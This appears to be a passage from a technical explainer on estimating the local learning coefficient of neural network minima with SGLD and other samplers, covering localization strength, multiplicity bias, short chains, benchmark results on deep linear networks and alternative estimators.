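The pull toward w* replaces the small ball in the definition of λ(w*). In a direction where the loss is flat, the chain then has a standard deviation of 1/√γ.

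### How far the pull lets the chain go

Suppose we start a chain for the product loss K = w₁²w₂² at (t, 0). The loss is flat along the w₁ axis, so a long enough chain also samples the origin unless 1/√γ is well below t. The pull toward the starting point must also be weak compared with the loss in the w₂ direction, where nβK has curvature 2nβt². So γ must be well above 1/t² and well below 2nβt².

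For n = 10⁶, nβ is about 72,000. At t = 0.1, the limits on γ are then 100 and about 1,450, which leaves little room between them. The limits meet at t ≈ 0.05, and closer to the origin than that, no value of γ satisfies both.

For two-parameter losses, we can calculate the value a perfect sampler would return at n = 10⁶ by integrating the density from step 2 with K in place of the training loss.

| Loss | Starting point | λ | m | Reading, γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
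|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁²w₂² | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| w₁²w₂² | (0.1, 0) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| w₁²w₂² | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | (0, 0) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | (0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

With γ = 1, the readings barely differ between any of these neighbours. The point (0, 1) of the second loss has twice the coefficient of the origin, but a perfect sampler gives 0.25 at one and 0.24 at the other, because most of its samples come from near the origin in both cases.

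A stronger pull lets the sampler distinguish points that are a distance of 1 apart, but it makes the estimate at the origin inaccurate, because the pull rather than the loss then confines the chain. Only directions in which K curves upward more strongly than the pull still contribute, so the estimate moves towards half the rank of the Hessian, which is zero at both origins. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10.

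### What multiplicity does to the reading

At the crossing of the product loss, even perfect sampling reads less than 1/2. If we sample the square [−1, 1]² with no pull, differentiating the logarithm of the total mass found earlier, with nβ in place of n, gives a reading of

1/2 − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96).

The estimate at the crossing is 0.42 at n = 10⁶ and only 0.46 at n = 10¹². In general, the estimate is too low by about (m − 1)/log(nβ). Someone who measures 0.42 at the crossing and 0.50 far out on the axis would correctly rank the crossing as more degenerate, but would wrongly conclude that its λ is lower.

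### Chains that stop early

In practice, chains are often too short for the pull to matter, and they stay local because they are short. In a flat direction, T steps of SGLD spread the chain by about √(ηT), and the pull takes about 2/(ηγ) steps to act. For linear networks with about 1,000 parameters, Lau and colleagues used η = 5 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and 10,000 steps. The chain then spreads by only 0.07 in each flat direction, and the pull would need four million steps to act. For their networks of 100 million parameters, the spread is about 0.03.

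A short chain avoids the first problem, since one that starts at (1, 0) never reaches the origin, but its estimate at the origin is too low. Suppose we use the settings for the small networks, with n = 10⁵, on the product loss. At (1, 0), the loss confines w₂ within a few hundred steps, and the estimate is close to 1/2. At the origin, both weights have spread by only 0.07 when the chain ends, so the estimate is at most about 0.2, whereas a perfect sampler would give 0.41. The short chain correctly ranks the origin as more degenerate, but it greatly exaggerates the difference between two points with the same λ.

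Larger steps help only up to a point. Where nβK has curvature s, a step size of η inflates the chain's variance by a factor of 1/(1 − ηs/4), and the chain diverges once ηs reaches 4. The most sharply curved direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest directions determine how many steps the chain needs. This may partly explain why the SGLD estimates of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues got worse as their networks became deeper and more degenerate.

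Lau and colleagues suggest two checks. One is to wait until the loss along the chain stops rising, since even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. The other is to calculate how often a Metropolis test, which corrects for step-size errors in conventional samplers, would accept the steps. They aim for 90% to 95%. (Their appendix has the advice backwards: acceptance below this range calls for smaller steps, not larger ones.)

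### A benchmark with known coefficients

Furman and Lau recount that the first tests of the estimator, in 2023, recovered the true λ only in toy models with two parameters. Lau and colleagues later tested SGLD on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the theoretical values. However, they compared estimates at randomly chosen minima with the lowest λ of each network, which is only a lower bound on the value at the chosen point. The test therefore could not show whether SGLD distinguishes one minimum from another.

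*From Global to Local* provides a better test. Hitchcock and Hoogland generate minima of linear networks with equal layer widths in two ways:

- At "special" minima, every weight matrix is the same diagonal matrix with r ones, where r is at most half the width. These are the most degenerate minima, and Aoyagi's formula gives their λ.
- At "generic" minima, each matrix has a random rank, with its ones in random positions. The rank pattern then gives λ. These minima are less degenerate on average.

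In both cases a random change of basis then makes the weights more realistic without changing λ or m. Finding λ at generic minima takes too long in large networks, so these minima were tested only in small ones.

| Approximate number of parameters | Layers | Width | Minima tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | special and generic |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | special |
| 1 million | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | special |
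| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | special |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | special |

The comparison included plain SGLD and four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so parameters with small gradients take larger steps. AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps. SGHMC gives the chain momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps with n = 10⁶, minibatches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, and only the last 10% of the steps counted. Each experiment covered 100 random learning problems.

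### Special and generic minima

In the small networks, the samplers behaved differently at the two kinds of minima.

| Sampler | Special minima | Generic minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | too low, more variable | accurate |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | accurate, more variable | accurate, more precise |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | at most slightly too high, more variable | consistently too high, less variable |

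Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the high readings of RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD at generic minima. The gap in the proof of the local rule for λ cannot be the cause, because at worst the rule gives too large a λ, which would make the readings look too low.

If the same errors occur at two minima of one network, the estimated coefficients would usually be in the right order, but the difference between them would be too large. This is because SGLD underestimates the coefficient at the more degenerate minimum, while RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD overestimate it at the less degenerate one. The errors could be worse in practice, because Hitchcock and Hoogland gave each sampler the step size with the best average accuracy, and finding that step size requires knowing the true λ.

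SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in the small networks, but RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did better at special minima in the larger ones. The latter two were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had a better combination of low error and low variance. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters and narrower at 100 million than at 10 million. SGLD could also reach an average error near zero, but at the step sizes where it did, a significant fraction of its chains diverged.

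When the true λ is unknown, an overly large step size is easier to detect with RMSPropSGLD than with AdamSGLD. RMSPropSGLD's estimates jump far above d/2, the theoretical maximum, whereas AdamSGLD's deteriorate gradually. Hitchcock and Hoogland also found RMSPropSGLD more consistent than SGLD on an attention head of a small language model, although the true λ there is unknown. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a sampler of this type to estimate λ in transformers.

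### Ranking pairs

Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often the samplers ranked pairs of minima correctly, giving the higher estimate to the minimum with the higher λ. In the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD ranked pairs well over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They ranked pairs well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate estimates, so an inaccurate estimate can still be useful for comparing minima.

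These rankings are weak evidence about neighbouring minima, because each pair comes from two randomly generated networks whose sizes can differ greatly. For example, among two-layer networks in the 100,000-parameter class with a zero true function, the lowest λ ranges from 937.5 at width 50 to 93,750 at width 500. Within the network of width 50, λ varies only from 937.5 to 1,250. A sampler could therefore rank most pairs of networks correctly and still fail to rank two minima of the same network.

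### Does multiplicity explain the low readings?

Multiplicity can explain only a small part of SGLD's low estimates at special minima. In a network with equal widths and at most five layers, the multiplicity m is at most 7, so with n = 10⁶ the leading-order shortfall (m − 1)/log(nβ) is at most 6/11.2, or about 0.54.

| Five-layer network | λ at special minima | m | Shortfall as a share of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
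| Width 5, true rank 2 | 11 | 7 | 4.9% |
| Width 25, true rank 7 | 248 | 7 | 0.2% |

Multiplicity should also lower every sampler's estimates, because it changes the average loss under the density they are all meant to sample. But RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did not give low estimates at special minima.

Slow exploration is a more likely cause. Special minima have more directions in which the loss rises slowly, and SGLD uses the same step size in every direction. Larger steps did not improve the estimates much at these minima and made more chains fail, as we would expect if the sharply curved directions limit the step size. Comparing special minima with similar λ but different m would show how much of the error comes from multiplicity.

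### Other estimators

Watanabe's 2013 work leads to an estimator that, unlike the one above, doesn't need the loss at w*. It takes the difference between the averages of nL_n at two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂, and divides it by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂. Imai later let the two temperatures approach each other, which turns the estimate into β² times the variance of nL_n.

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, return to a single average at β = 1/log n. Instead of the loss at w*, they subtract the training loss of the prediction averaged over the ordinary posterior. They compared the methods by fitting a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 observations from a single Poisson distribution, where the model's λ is 0.75.

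| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 1.5β₁ | 0.777 | 0.23 |
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 5β₁ | 0.773 | 0.09 |
| Variance | 0.754 | 0.13 |
| Takio and Suzuki | 0.758 | 0.07 |

All these methods converge to the true λ with an error of order 1/√log n, so their estimates improve very slowly with more data. They also estimate the coefficient of a whole model. To apply them to one minimum, we would have to confine the sampler, and we would face the problems with the pull again.

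Neither the two-temperature method nor the variance method removes the effect of the multiplicity m. On the product loss at n = 10⁶, both would give 0.42 at the crossing under perfect sampling. The variance method's estimate is only about 0.006 below the original estimator's, a difference too small to reveal m in practice.

Minibatches also cause a problem for the variance method, because random differences between them cancel in an average of losses but add to the variance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* proposes a variance-based estimate that corrects for noise.

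Another option is to keep the estimator and change the sampler. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses the No-U-Turn sampler, which sets the length of its moves automatically. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the full dataset and a Metropolis test, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The estimates were nearly identical for 100 to 100,000 examples, so minibatches did little harm. But both samplers used the same small step size, so they could have agreed without either exploring the whole region.

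### Missing guarantees

Watanabe proved that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased if we sample the tempered posterior exactly on a compact region. Lau and colleagues replace that region with a Gaussian factor of strength γ centered at w*, and they only conjecture that the result is still λ(w*) under suitable conditions on γ. A fixed γ cannot be enough at every minimum. The Gaussian is positive everywhere, so as n grows the density concentrates on the most degenerate minima, however far they are from w*. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴ with the Gaussian centered at (0, 1), the estimate would tend to 1/4 instead of 1/2. γ would have to grow with n, but no one has proved how fast.

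There is also no proof that SGLD samples the right density near a degenerate minimum. *From Global to Local* explains that the standard convergence theorems require the gradient to grow at most linearly far from the minimum. The loss of a linear network with L layers is a polynomial of degree 2L, so its gradient grows too fast when L ≥ 2. Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved in 2011 that the full-data version of SGLD diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

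That result concerns the whole parameter space, but a short chain near a minimum may never reach the steep regions that cause the divergence. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore call for local convergence theorems. To support comparisons between neighbouring minima, such a theorem would need to bound both how far the chain travels and the error in its average loss after a given number of steps.
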